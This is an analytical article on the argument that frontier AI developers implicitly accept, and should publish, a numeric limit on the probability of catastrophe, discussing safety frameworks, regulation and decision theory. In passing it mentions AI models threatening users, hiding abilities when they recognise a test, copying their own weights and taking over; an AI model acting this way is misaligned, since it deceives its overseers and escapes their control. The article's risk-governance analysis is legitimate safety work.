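# The implicit risk tolerance argument for stating numeric AI risk limits

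## Risk limits, risk estimates and what AI developers publish

Some researchers in AI governance want AI developers to publish the highest probability of catastrophe they will accept, and the implicit risk tolerance argument supports this demand. Catastrophe here means an outcome such as mass death, human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI. Proponents argue that a developer accepts some probability of catastrophe every time it goes ahead with a new model, even if it has no figure and would rather not pick one, so silence about the figure only hides the choice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that without an explicit tolerance, companies define acceptable risk implicitly, through the safeguards they choose. The unstated figure that such a choice supposedly implies is called an implicit limit.

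Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, decide whether to start a large training run, whether to let their own staff use the resulting model, and whether to release it. Each step has different dangers. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and a model used inside the company could misuse its access to the company's systems. Releasing the model makes it available to anyone who wants help with a crime.

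Senior executives usually make the final decisions about risk. Stelling and colleagues quote OpenAI's rule that its leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide. Most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no part in these decisions, which is one reason advocates of numeric limits want the figure published and not just set internally.

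### Estimates, limits and thresholds

A risk estimate is the probability someone assigns to a stated harm, given a decision. A risk limit is the highest probability of that harm at which someone will still proceed. Writers on AI also call a risk limit a risk tolerance or a risk threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses "risk thresholds" for those that "simply state how much risk would be too much". A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers further safeguards, and it does not include a probability.

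Suppose an AI developer requires extra safeguards before it releases any model that can help a novice build a weapon. Testers find that a new model can do this, so it has crossed the capability threshold. The developer adds filters and user checks, then asks its analysts how likely it now is that releasing the model would lead to a mass-casualty attack within a year. Their answer of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, is the risk estimate. The board had already set a risk limit of 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, above which it would not release a model. The estimate is below the limit, so the developer releases the model.

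Now suppose that a key laboratory ingredient becomes cheap and easy to buy, and the analysts raise their estimate to 0.2%. The model is now over the risk limit, even though its capabilities, and so its position relative to the capability threshold, haven't changed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) criticises capability thresholds because they are a proxy for risk and often leave out outside circumstances, such as who the attackers are and what other resources they have.

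The estimate and the limit also differ because an estimate is a claim about the world that evidence can show to be false, while a limit is a choice that can be reckless or too cautious but not false. Two companies could agree on the 0.05% estimate and still disagree about the release because they had set different limits.

No release of an AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can get a figure like 0.05% by counting past cases. The figure expresses a credence, a degree of belief stated as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is as likely as drawing a red ball at random from a bag of three red balls and seven black ones. People can have credences about events that will happen once or never, so they can estimate the risk from AI, though such estimates leave plenty of room for dispute.

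Expected value is the usual way to combine credences with what is at stake. It is the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. Let the benefits of releasing the invented model count as +10, a catastrophe as −10,000, and holding the model back as 0. With a 0.05% chance of catastrophe, the expected value of release is

0.9995 × 10 − 0.0005 × 10,000 = 9.995 − 5 = 4.995,

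which beats holding back. With a 0.1% chance it is 9.99 − 10 = −0.01, a shade worse than holding back. For a company with these values, then, a limit of just under 0.1% falls out of the arithmetic. A company that valued the catastrophe at −1,000,000 would get about −490 at the original 0.05% and would stop. Not every limit comes from a sum of this sort, of course. A board may adopt one because a regulator insists, or because other industries have something similar.

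### Numeric limits in aviation and nuclear power

Some dangerous industries have used published figures for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, according to a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration document cited by Koessler and colleagues. If a fleet of one type of aircraft flies a total of ten million hours, that allows roughly a 1% chance that a given failure of this kind ever happens.

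The same paper cites two figures for UK nuclear power from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (2020). A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, meaning one plant over one year, is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so the British scheme leaves room for argument in that range, whereas the American figure is a single threshold.

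Both schemes name a harm, a probability and a unit of exposure, and the number means little without the other two. One in a billion per flight-hour is strict; one in a billion per second would be 3,600 times laxer. A limit for AI would need the same parts. Stelling and colleagues offer as an illustration a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. The template in Koessler and colleagues leaves the numbers blank: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. (That template limits added risk, the part that would be absent if the developer did not proceed, and leaves total risk alone.)

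Authors in this field often describe a risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity, which can mislead. Taken literally, that definition makes a 1% chance of $500 million in damage equivalent to a 10% chance of $50 million, since both products are $5 million. A risk limit here instead specifies a harm and then caps its probability. Stelling and colleagues also allow for this form, as a bound on the probability of a scenario that the company has described in words.

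The comparison with aircraft and reactors is limited because those industries built up their safety practices by learning from accidents. Some of the AI harms at issue might be irreversible or global, and a developer could not count on having a series of smaller accidents to learn from and correct its estimates.

### What developers publish

By December 2025 twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework, a document explaining how a developer tests its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.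 OpenAI has a "High" level for abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for abilities that open up new ones. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds on the ground that they leave flexibility while risk assessment methods are still developing.

The natural place to state a probability is the next step, where the developer explains how safe a model must be once it has crossed the threshold, but the wording there is vague. OpenAI's safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic's are meant to reduce risk to "acceptable levels". Neither phrase specifies whether a risk of 1 in 100 would be acceptable, or whether it would have to be as low as 1 in a million.

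Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, made the fullest check of the frameworks. They marked the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, using a scale that runs from 0% for no mention, through 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90%, to 100% for the highest possible standard. One researcher first marked most of the criteria and a second marked those on governance. Two others then reviewed all 780 marks for consistency. The totals are weighted averages of the marks. Firm promises earned more than phrases like "we may consider". The researchers looked only at the frameworks, so a company with careful private practices but a framework that gives little detail scores badly. They also gave credit for having a commitment without judging whether it was a good one.

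Stelling and colleagues scored only three companies above 10% on defining a risk tolerance, namely Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%). No company expressed its tolerance as a product of severity and probability. OpenAI received 10% on that criterion for quantifying severe harm (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), though it gives no probability for that harm. Meta also received 10%, for hoping that risk quantification would improve. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, because it considers its misalignment thresholds exploratory. Almost no company described seeking outside guidance on what its tolerance should be.

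OpenAI's 16% mostly reflects credit for defining its risk tolerance in words, rather than progress towards a numeric limit. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published weights for a very similar set of criteria in *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The company's definition of its tolerance counts for four fifths of the score, and the process behind it for one fifth. The definition's share is divided equally between a definition in words, a partly numerical one and a fully numerical one. OpenAI scored 50% for the first, 10% for the second, and zero for the third and for process. The three definition marks average 20%, and four fifths of that is 16%. The same calculation comes within one percentage point of the scores for Meta and xAI. Under these weights, a company with a flawless tolerance in words, but no numbers and no process,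 would score about 27%. The single-digit scores therefore mean that most companies had not clearly defined a tolerance in words either.

Three of the evaluation's authors helped to write the risk management framework that supplied its criteria. That framework draws on aviation and nuclear power, and they describe the benchmark as aspirational. A reader who doubts that AI developers should imitate nuclear operators could therefore give a low percentage little weight. The finding that none of the twelve frameworks paired a severity with a probability does not depend on the benchmark, but it applies only to the versions evaluated. The evaluation covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that the gap may exist because there are not yet methods for setting and measuring a risk tolerance for frontier AI, whereas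 companies could already adopt board committees and audits from other industries.

xAI came closest to stating a numeric limit. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute table gave it 75% for a partly numerical tolerance and 50% for a fully numerical one, while the other four companies in the table got 10% or less. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), a new version issued the following month, gives particular attention to requests that carry a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of killing over a hundred people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. This wording puts numbers on the severity of the harm but not on its probability.

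That framework does contain figures under the heading of risk acceptance. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes two of them: a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie, and an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted queries. Both are pass marks that cap how often a model may misbehave on a set of test questions. Turning an answer rate of 1 in 20 into a chance of a hundred deaths would require knowing who is asking, how often, and what they could do with the answers.

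### What the EU and California require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives those companies one way to comply. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, companies that sign must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify, but they may do so in words. The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate", a grid entry such as "probability: unlikely" against "impact: high", and an estimate in percentages and sums in euros.

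Signatories must then set acceptance criteria. For each systemic risk, they normally define measurable tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may add risk estimates to the definition of a tier. They must explain how the tiers show that the risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that miss a model's full abilities or safeguards that users get around. If the risk is not acceptable, they may not proceed with developing, selling or using the model until they have dealt with it. Before a model goes on the market, they must also normally give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies their conclusion in detail.

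The Code therefore requires companies to decide explicitly whether the risk is acceptable and makes the decision to proceed depend on that, but a company can comply fully without stating a probability. Companies still choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must do so in advance. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* contrasts this with leaving the matter to their discretion around the time of release, and reports that developers had typically just compared test results with capability thresholds, without estimating the risk itself. California's Senate Bill 53 requires less on this point. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither the Code nor the bill sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

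Developers have since written new frameworks with these rules in mind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers both the Code and the Californian law and keeps the company's earlier framework as its foundation. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect at the end of June, commits the company to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk, applying acceptance criteria with a margin of safety, and proceeding only if the risks are acceptable. The framework gives no figure for acceptable risk and describes the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios as difficult to predict directly. When developers describe the risk they are running, they tend to use words rather than numbers, as Anthropic does when it rates the risk from its models.

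## The argument, premise by premise

Wording of this kind prompted the demand for numbers. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first "responsible scaling policy", an early safety framework that tied more capable models to stronger safeguards. In it the company called a coming class of models "unlikely" to survive on their own in the real world, and "unlikely" to get past even simple security and steal their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Siméon Campos, writing as simeon_c (2023), objected in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* that with a catastrophe at stake, it matters greatly whether "unlikely" means 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He found 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 alarmingly high, and doubted that Anthropic could demonstrate a figure below 1 in 1,000.

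He wants a numeric limit so that companies can be held accountable. If a company calls an event unlikely and it happens anyway, outsiders can't tell whether the company managed the risk badly or had terrible luck. A limit fixed in advance, such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity, would give them something to check. He also thinks that people whose lives are at risk should know how large the risk is and what benefits are meant to justify it. But he criticizes developers for having no limit, rather than for keeping an existing one secret.

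Koessler and colleagues added the idea that companies are already choosing how much risk to accept. They raise it in reply to the objection that setting a limit means deciding how much a human life is worth, how much future generations count, and how cautious to be when nobody knows much, all of which people will disagree about. They answer that companies settle these questions implicitly whenever they develop and deploy a model, so the difficulty is a reason to start the discussion early. They write that companies making such decisions "necessarily accept some level of risk". For example, a company that deploys a system might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone malicious acquires a biological weapon by following its instructions.

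In the same paragraph they say that companies do not appear to have clear limits on the risk they will accept. So on their account a company can accept a risk without having a clear limit, which is a much weaker claim than that every decision contains one. Because risk estimates for AI are unreliable, they want limits to inform decisions, not determine them. A company that went over a limit might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but it could still go ahead if the benefits were substantial or it had good reason to distrust the estimate.

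In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) agree with Stelling and colleagues that developers set a tolerance implicitly through their safeguards, and add that most outsiders cannot tell what it is. Their framework also contains a mechanism that would explain this. A risk model, meaning a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, links an AI model's capability, the strength of its safeguards and the amount of risk tolerated, so that fixing any two determines the third. Developers are meant to start from the tolerance and work out the safeguards, but the same calculation can run backwards. Suppose that, according to the risk model, an AI model with a given set of filters brings a 10% chance per year that someone uses it to damage critical infrastructure. A developer that releases it with those filters has then accepted that 10%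 risk, whether or not anyone there wrote the figure down. (The paper also gives a 10% annual chance of such damage as its own example of a stated limit.) A developer that has no risk model can't have done this calculation in either direction.

If the safeguards can't reach the required strength, Campos and colleagues want development to stop until they can. They would rather have regulators set the figure through a democratic process, and they treat a developer's own figure as a stopgap. But they use "risk tolerance" inconsistently, defining it as the risk that society is willing to accept and then writing of developers defining "their" tolerance. A company's choice of filters may be evidence of the risk the company will accept, but it isn't evidence of what society will accept.

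*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, contains the longest list of demands. The three write as individuals in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they think that building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, with the current level of understanding would most likely end in disaster. They reviewed five companies' frameworks and ask each company for its estimate of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, the error rates of its tests, and the highest remaining risk at which it would still continue. They say a company should put a number on its uncertainty "even if that number is itself a guess".

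The guess they have in mind is a risk estimate, not a limit. Their example is a 5% chance of catastrophe by some route that nobody has anticipated. They point out that even a rough figure is useful because 20%, 2% and 0.2% chances of disaster have very different practical implications. They would prefer the figures to be public, but would accept sharing them in closed sessions with auditors and regulators, provided these people could halt the work. A company that finds the risk high has to either stop or state explicitly why continuing is worth it.

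Collman and colleagues take the frameworks to imply a belief that any risk left out is small enough to ignore. Campos and his co-authors infer a risk tolerance from much the same omissions. A developer that goes ahead may be confident that the risk is low, willing to tolerate a high one, or both, which makes it hard to infer a numeric tolerance from the decision to proceed.

### Six premises and three conclusions

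None of these authors sets out the whole argument. Assembled from their texts, it runs:

1. If the developer proceeds, the probability of catastrophe is above zero.
2. Whoever decides to proceed knows this, or should.
3. By proceeding, they accept that probability.
4. So there is a highest probability they would accept, whether or not they have stated it.
5. If they have not stated it, the limit is hidden, not absent.
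6. They should state it.

An example from Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, helps to keep the steps apart. You are in a taxi with your two closest family members when the bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deciding whether to release GPT-5. He acknowledges three differences. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case, much more is at stake in it, for good and for ill, and the taxi driver, unlike Altman, asks the people he would put at risk.

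Suppose the driver ignores your answer, jumps, and lands safely. He still took a 1% risk with four lives. It doesn't follow that he applied a limit, meaning that he would have braked if a crash had been likely enough, perhaps at 50%. Even if he did, it doesn't follow that his limit was a particular figure, such as 3%, since he may have no idea whether he would have jumped at 5%.

The argument about AI developers can aim at any of these, and what it needs grows accordingly.

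| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The developer took a risk. | Premise 1, and the fact that the developer went ahead |
| The developer applied a limit. | Premises 1 to 4, with actual knowledge in premise 2 |
| The developer applied a particular number and should publish it. | All six premises, and the assumption that the limit is a single number |

A person can take a risk without being aware of it. A driver who speeds onto a drawbridge without noticing that it is opening endangers his passengers as much as a driver who notices. But to apply a limit, a person needs some sense of how likely the harm is, so that they can compare it with the limit, and someone who should have known about a risk may still have had no such sense. The inference from accepting a probability to having a limit also depends on what "accept" means, since a person can accept an option that carries a risk without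 accepting the risk itself.

The argument assumes that the limit is a single number, though none of the six premises says so. A person may well have a point at which they would refuse but be unable to give a figure for it. Häggström, for example, would refuse the jump at 1% but would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal accident, so his limit for a taxi ride lies somewhere in a gap of 28 orders of magnitude. On AI, he borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses it for the highest probability of human extinction from AI that a person would accept and puts his own at 2%. Häggström declines to give his, saying only that it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages.

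Companies can also state a limit without a number. Google promised in 2018 that, where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues count this as a risk threshold, though a very vague one.

Having a limit doesn't by itself oblige a company to disclose it, so the demand for publication also needs a reason why outsiders are entitled to the figure. The reason given in simeon_c is that people at risk should know how much risk they face. That would hold even if developers had no implicit limits.

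### Is the probability above zero?

If the first premise is to describe the risk people accepted, its probability has to be a credence that fits the evidence at the time. For example, before the Trinity test in July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, some Manhattan Project physicists wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and, as Häggström recounts, found this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so in one sense the probability was zero all along, but the people in charge did not know that when they went ahead.

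A developer might still reply that its credence in catastrophe is zero. Taken literally, this is an extraordinary thing to believe. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences, the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

If P(H) is zero, the right-hand side is zero for any evidence to which the rule applies. Someone with a credence of zero would therefore have to keep it even while a model copied itself across the internet and locked its developers out. A company that tests its models for catastrophic abilities clearly has a credence above zero, or it wouldn't run the tests.

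Good test results cannot bring the probability down to zero either. Collman and colleagues point out that tests show only the minimum a model can do, because users may later get more out of it with extra training or better tools. Häggström adds that no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and that a model capable of recognising a test could hide its abilities. simeon_c answered people who saw no risk in sight in 2023 by pointing out that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened users after months of testing, and that developers could not stop people from talking models out of their restrictions. These failures show that developers did not fully control their models, which supports a probability above zero but does little to establish how far above.

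The claim that the risk is negligible is harder to answer than the claim that it is zero. As stated, the first premise covers any probability above zero, however small. Häggström notes that whenever he crosses a street, he has some chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. He thinks this chance is greater than 10⁻³⁰. If any probability above zero were enough, every pedestrian would have an implicit limit for global catastrophe and a duty to publish it. The premise therefore needs the stronger claim that the probability is large enough to matter to the decision, and that claim needs evidence.

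How large a risk must be before a developer needs to justify it depends on the stakes. With eight billion people alive, a one in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths in expectation, which Häggström considers an awful lot for a single product. He doesn't conclude from this figure alone that such a risk is forbidden, because decision theorists dispute whether one may multiply very small probabilities by very large harms. Even so, a developer that calls its risk "negligible" needs to justify it if it means one in a million, but not if it means 10⁻³⁰.

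A developer that calls a risk negligible has more or less granted that it has a limit, because the word means that the risk is too small to affect the decision, which suggests that a bigger one would affect it. The developer is claiming only that its estimate is well below that limit. That leaves the estimate open to dispute, and the advocates want developers to show how they reached it. Collman and his co-authors invite developers that think the risk is acceptably low to quantify that belief where others can criticise it. They allow that some companies could credibly call the risk negligible, but think Anthropic would find this harder because it is more aware of the danger. Campos and colleagues would let a developer leave a known risk out of its assessment only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and only if the developer justifies the omission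 in writing.

Developers more often say that they cannot rule a danger out. This means only that they lack proof of safety, and it can be true whether the chance of the danger is one in a million or one in three. Reassuring phrases are just as imprecise. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources, which would still have been correct if there was a 40% chance that it could. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues observed that companies studying how their models might cause large-scale harm seemed to focus much more on whether such harm was possible than on how likely it was.

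Critics also sometimes treat failing to rule out a risk as accepting it. simeon_c suggests that "catastrophic scaling" might be the apt name if developers can't rule out a 1% risk of extinction. But failing to show that a risk is below 1% does not make it 1%. The suggestion relies on a rule from safety engineering that whoever creates a danger has to prove it acceptably small, and that "we don't know" counts as a failure. This seems a sensible rule for a technology that might kill everyone. However, the rule is about when a developer may go ahead. A developer that breaks it without knowing whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 0.001% has accepted that uncertainty, rather than a 1% chance of extinction.

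Another objection to the first premise is that holding back may be riskier than going ahead. Suppose a lorry with failed brakes is rolling towards the taxi, with a 3% chance of killing everyone if the taxi stays put. Jumping the bridge still carries a 1% risk but is now the safer choice, and nobody would accuse the driver of risking lives to save five minutes. Some people at AI companies see themselves in this position. According to Häggström, they believe it matters for humanity that their company builds superintelligence before others do. simeon_c calls a clause that lets a company race ahead on such grounds a "white knight clause", and answers that no company thinks of itself as the bad guy.

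A company that gives this reply is denying that it adds any risk. The total risk is above zero whether or not the company proceeds, so if the first premise refers to total risk, it is hard to dispute but has little bearing on the company's choice. If it refers to added risk, which is the reading that matters, a company can sincerely reject it. Collman and colleagues accept that a developer might believe its work reduces risk on balance, but they knew of no published analysis in which Anthropic weighed the risk it was causing against the risk it was removing. A company that makes this defence has compared two probabilities, however roughly, so it can't easily object that the subject is too uncertain for estimates.

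### Do the people who go ahead know about the risk?

On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act in line with human goals, replied publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, quotes him as adding that Anthropic is trying its best but does not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence aligned. Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low.

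Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback, spoke out at about the same time. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In November, lecturing in Toronto, he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He then said in an interview published on 16 November, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which listeners in Toronto could not have worked out from the word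 "high".

By then Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. In the filing for its stock market listing in October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic gave this warning as a company, but it claimed only that these risks were possible, and companies use such filings to list almost anything that might go wrong.

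Häggström had already concluded in 2025 that ignorance of the danger could not explain the leading companies' behaviour. Altman had described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had put the risk at 10 to 25%, and both men had signed a public statement on extinction risk in 2023. Given this record and the statements of 2026, it would be hard for OpenAI or Anthropic to claim to be unaware of the risk.

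The figures don't have to be accurate to support the second premise. If the taxi driver believes the chance of a crash is 1% and the true figure is 0.01%, he has still shown that he is willing to take what he believes is a 1% risk. It matters more whose figures they are. Hubinger leads a research team, and Christiano is one of several board members. The colleagues who share a decision with them may put the risk at 0.1% or have no figure in mind, in which case it isn't obvious what the company as a whole believes. The two estimates also cover different risks. Hubinger's is for the death of all humans over ten years, and Christiano's is for a loss of control over one year, which some people might survive.

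A larger problem is that these estimates don't give the risk of any single decision. Hubinger's two judgements, that existing models pose little risk and that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, are consistent because he is worried about systems that don't exist yet. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over fifty independent releases, each would carry a risk of about 0.2%. In reality, most of the risk would presumably fall on a few of the later, more capable models, leaving even less for the rest. So a company can truthfully say that almost every release is low-risk, while some of its own staff think the series as a whole has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Häggström similarly warns that anyone who accepts a 2% chance of extinction for GPT-5 would presumably accept it for GPT-6 and for each rival model too. At 2% per release, the odds of human survival fall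 below one half by the thirty-fifth release.

The public statements are therefore much better evidence about the decision to keep building more powerful systems than about the decision to release a particular one. This is a difficulty for the argument as its advocates present it, because Koessler and colleagues write about individual decisions to train or deploy a model.

Christiano told Patel that the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved ahead at full speed, without precautions that would slow them down much. If his overall figure is about 10%, he must put the risk below 10% if they do slow down. So in his view the industry's conduct adds to the probability of a takeover. A developer denies adding to this risk when it says that others would build the technology anyway. Christiano gave no figure for the difference, and he was talking about developers in general, so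 a single company could agree with him and still say that it would achieve nothing by slowing down alone.

The words "or should" in the second premise cover the developer that never considered the risk. Suppose the taxi driver was looking at his phone and drove onto the opening bridge by accident. He was negligent, but he did not decide that a 1% chance of killing his passengers was tolerable to save five minutes. If he were asked afterwards what limit he had applied, he would have to make one up. Similarly, a developer that never considered the risk can fairly be told to assess it next time, but it has no hidden limit to reveal.

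After so many public warnings, nearly all frontier developers have probably thought about catastrophe in general, but they may not have considered particular routes to it. Collman and colleagues criticise Meta's 2025 framework because it covers a catastrophic outcome only if someone can identify a causal pathway leading to it. Under such a rule, a company may know that AI could be catastrophic and never have considered the route by which a catastrophe actually arrives. The 5% they suggest for unanticipated routes lets a company account for such dangers without being able to describe them. Without some such figure or judgement, a company's general awareness of danger gives little reason to think that it accepted any particular probability.

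## What a decision reveals about a risk limit

The fourth premise moves from a risk that a developer accepted to the highest risk it would have accepted. If the developer decides by expected value, this move is sound, because its values fix a limit even if nobody there has worked it out. Let B be the gain from proceeding if all goes well and L the loss in a catastrophe, and count not proceeding as zero. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the expected value of proceeding is

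(1 − p) × B − p × L.

This is above zero whenever

p < B / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, at which proceeding and holding back are equally good. With B = 1 and L = 1,000, it is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. With L = 10,000, it is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. Only the ratio of L to B matters, so the invented release with a benefit of 10 and a catastrophe valued at −10,000 also had a limit of just under 0.1%.

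When L is far larger than B, the break-even probability is about B/L, so it rises in proportion to the benefit. A developer that would accept at most a 0.1% risk for some benefit should accept up to 0.2% for twice the benefit, but only 0.01% for a tenth of it. So even a consistent developer has a different limit for each size of benefit. A published limit of 0.1% would mean little unless the company also described the benefits meant to justify the risk, which simeon_c also wanted companies to do.

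Counting not proceeding as zero also assumes that holding back is safe. Suppose instead that it carries a probability q of the same catastrophe, like the lorry rolling towards the taxi. Proceeding then pays when

p < (B + qL) / (B + L).

With B = 1, L = 1,000 and q = 3%, the limit on total risk is about 3.1%, about thirty times higher than before. The limit on added risk, p − q, is still just under 0.1%. Two developers with the same values could therefore publish total-risk limits of 0.1% and 3.1% only because one of them thinks its rivals are dangerous.

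### What an observer can infer

Suppose a developer goes ahead, and an observer knows that it decides by expected value. The observer can infer that the developer's risk estimate was below its limit, but not what either number was. The developer would go ahead with an estimate of one in a million and a limit of one in 100,000, but also with an estimate of 20% and a limit of 30%.

An observer who also knows the developer's risk estimate can put a bound on its limit. A developer that releases a model at an estimated risk of 0.05% must have a limit of at least 0.05%, so it must consider the catastrophe less than about 2,000 times as bad as the benefit is good. Some industry leaders have mentioned risk figures in public, but Amodei's, 10% or 25% at the upper end, are for AI as a whole and not for one decision by Anthropic, so nobody can infer his values from them in this way. If one decision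 did add a 10% risk, going ahead would imply that Anthropic considered the catastrophe less than nine times as bad as the benefit was good. At 25%, the ratio would be less than three.

To find an upper bound, the observer needs a refusal. If the developer that released a model at 0.05% then holds back another with the same stakes at 0.2%, its limit lies between the two. More cases would narrow the gap, provided the stakes are the same. If the benefits differ, the developer could consistently refuse to release a minor update at 0.05% and then release a major new model at 0.2%. If a catastrophe counts as −1,000, the refusal shows only that the update was worth less than about 0.5, and the release shows that the new model was worth more than about 2. A benefit a little over four times as large is enough to explain both decisions.

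Decisions not to release a model are also hard to interpret. A company may hold a model back because it costs too much to run or because a better one is nearly ready, and still mention safety in its announcement.

The size of the loss is a worse problem. Someone who counts the eight billion people alive today and gives equal weight to eight trillion who might live later will think extinction about a thousand times worse than someone who counts only the living. If the benefit is fixed at 1 and the loss could be anything from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the break-even probability could be anything from 0.1% to 0.0001%. The inferred limit is therefore as uncertain as the loss. Even the developer may be unable to infer its own limit this way, because it may never have discussed whether future people count.

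### Why choices alone cannot separate probability from value

A familiar way to find out someone's credence in an ordinary event is to offer them a bet. If Ann would pay at most 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow, her credence in rain seems to be 0.5.

That inference assumes that a pound is worth as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one, but it may be worth more on a wet day because she needs money for a taxi. If it is worth twice as much, she would pay up to 50p even if her credence in rain were only one third. Her gain would be half as likely as her loss but matter twice as much, so the two would balance.

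Decision theorists call utility state-dependent when the value of a prize depends on the state of the world in which it arrives. Choices based on expected value depend only on the products of probability and value. If you double the value of everything that happens in the rain and halve the odds of rain, every choice stays the same, so choices alone can't reveal the odds you assign. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane examined this problem in 1990. It affects even the standard theorems that derive a person's probabilities from their preferences. Those theorems give a unique answer only if we assume that prizes have the same value in every state, and no choice can confirm that assumption.

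Suppose one AI developer puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1% and thinks it would be 50 times as bad as the benefit is good. A second puts the risk at 0.01% and thinks it would be 5,000 times as bad. Both go ahead, and both would stop if the benefit fell by about half. An observer could hardly tell them apart by watching how they react to bigger and smaller benefits, even though the first has a risk limit of about 2% and the second has one of about 0.02%.

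Extinction is an extreme case because it changes what everything is worth. Someone offered a ticket that pays a million pounds if all humans die before 2040 should pay nothing for it, even if she thinks the chance is 10%, because she would not be there to collect. An observer who assumed that money keeps its value would conclude that she thought the chance was zero. Giving her the money first helps a little. She could take £100 now and promise to repay £200 in 2040 if humanity is still here. Ignoring interest, this deal breaks even at a 50% chance of extinction, so accepting it could suggest that she thinks the chance is at least that high. But she might also accept because she needs £100 this week.

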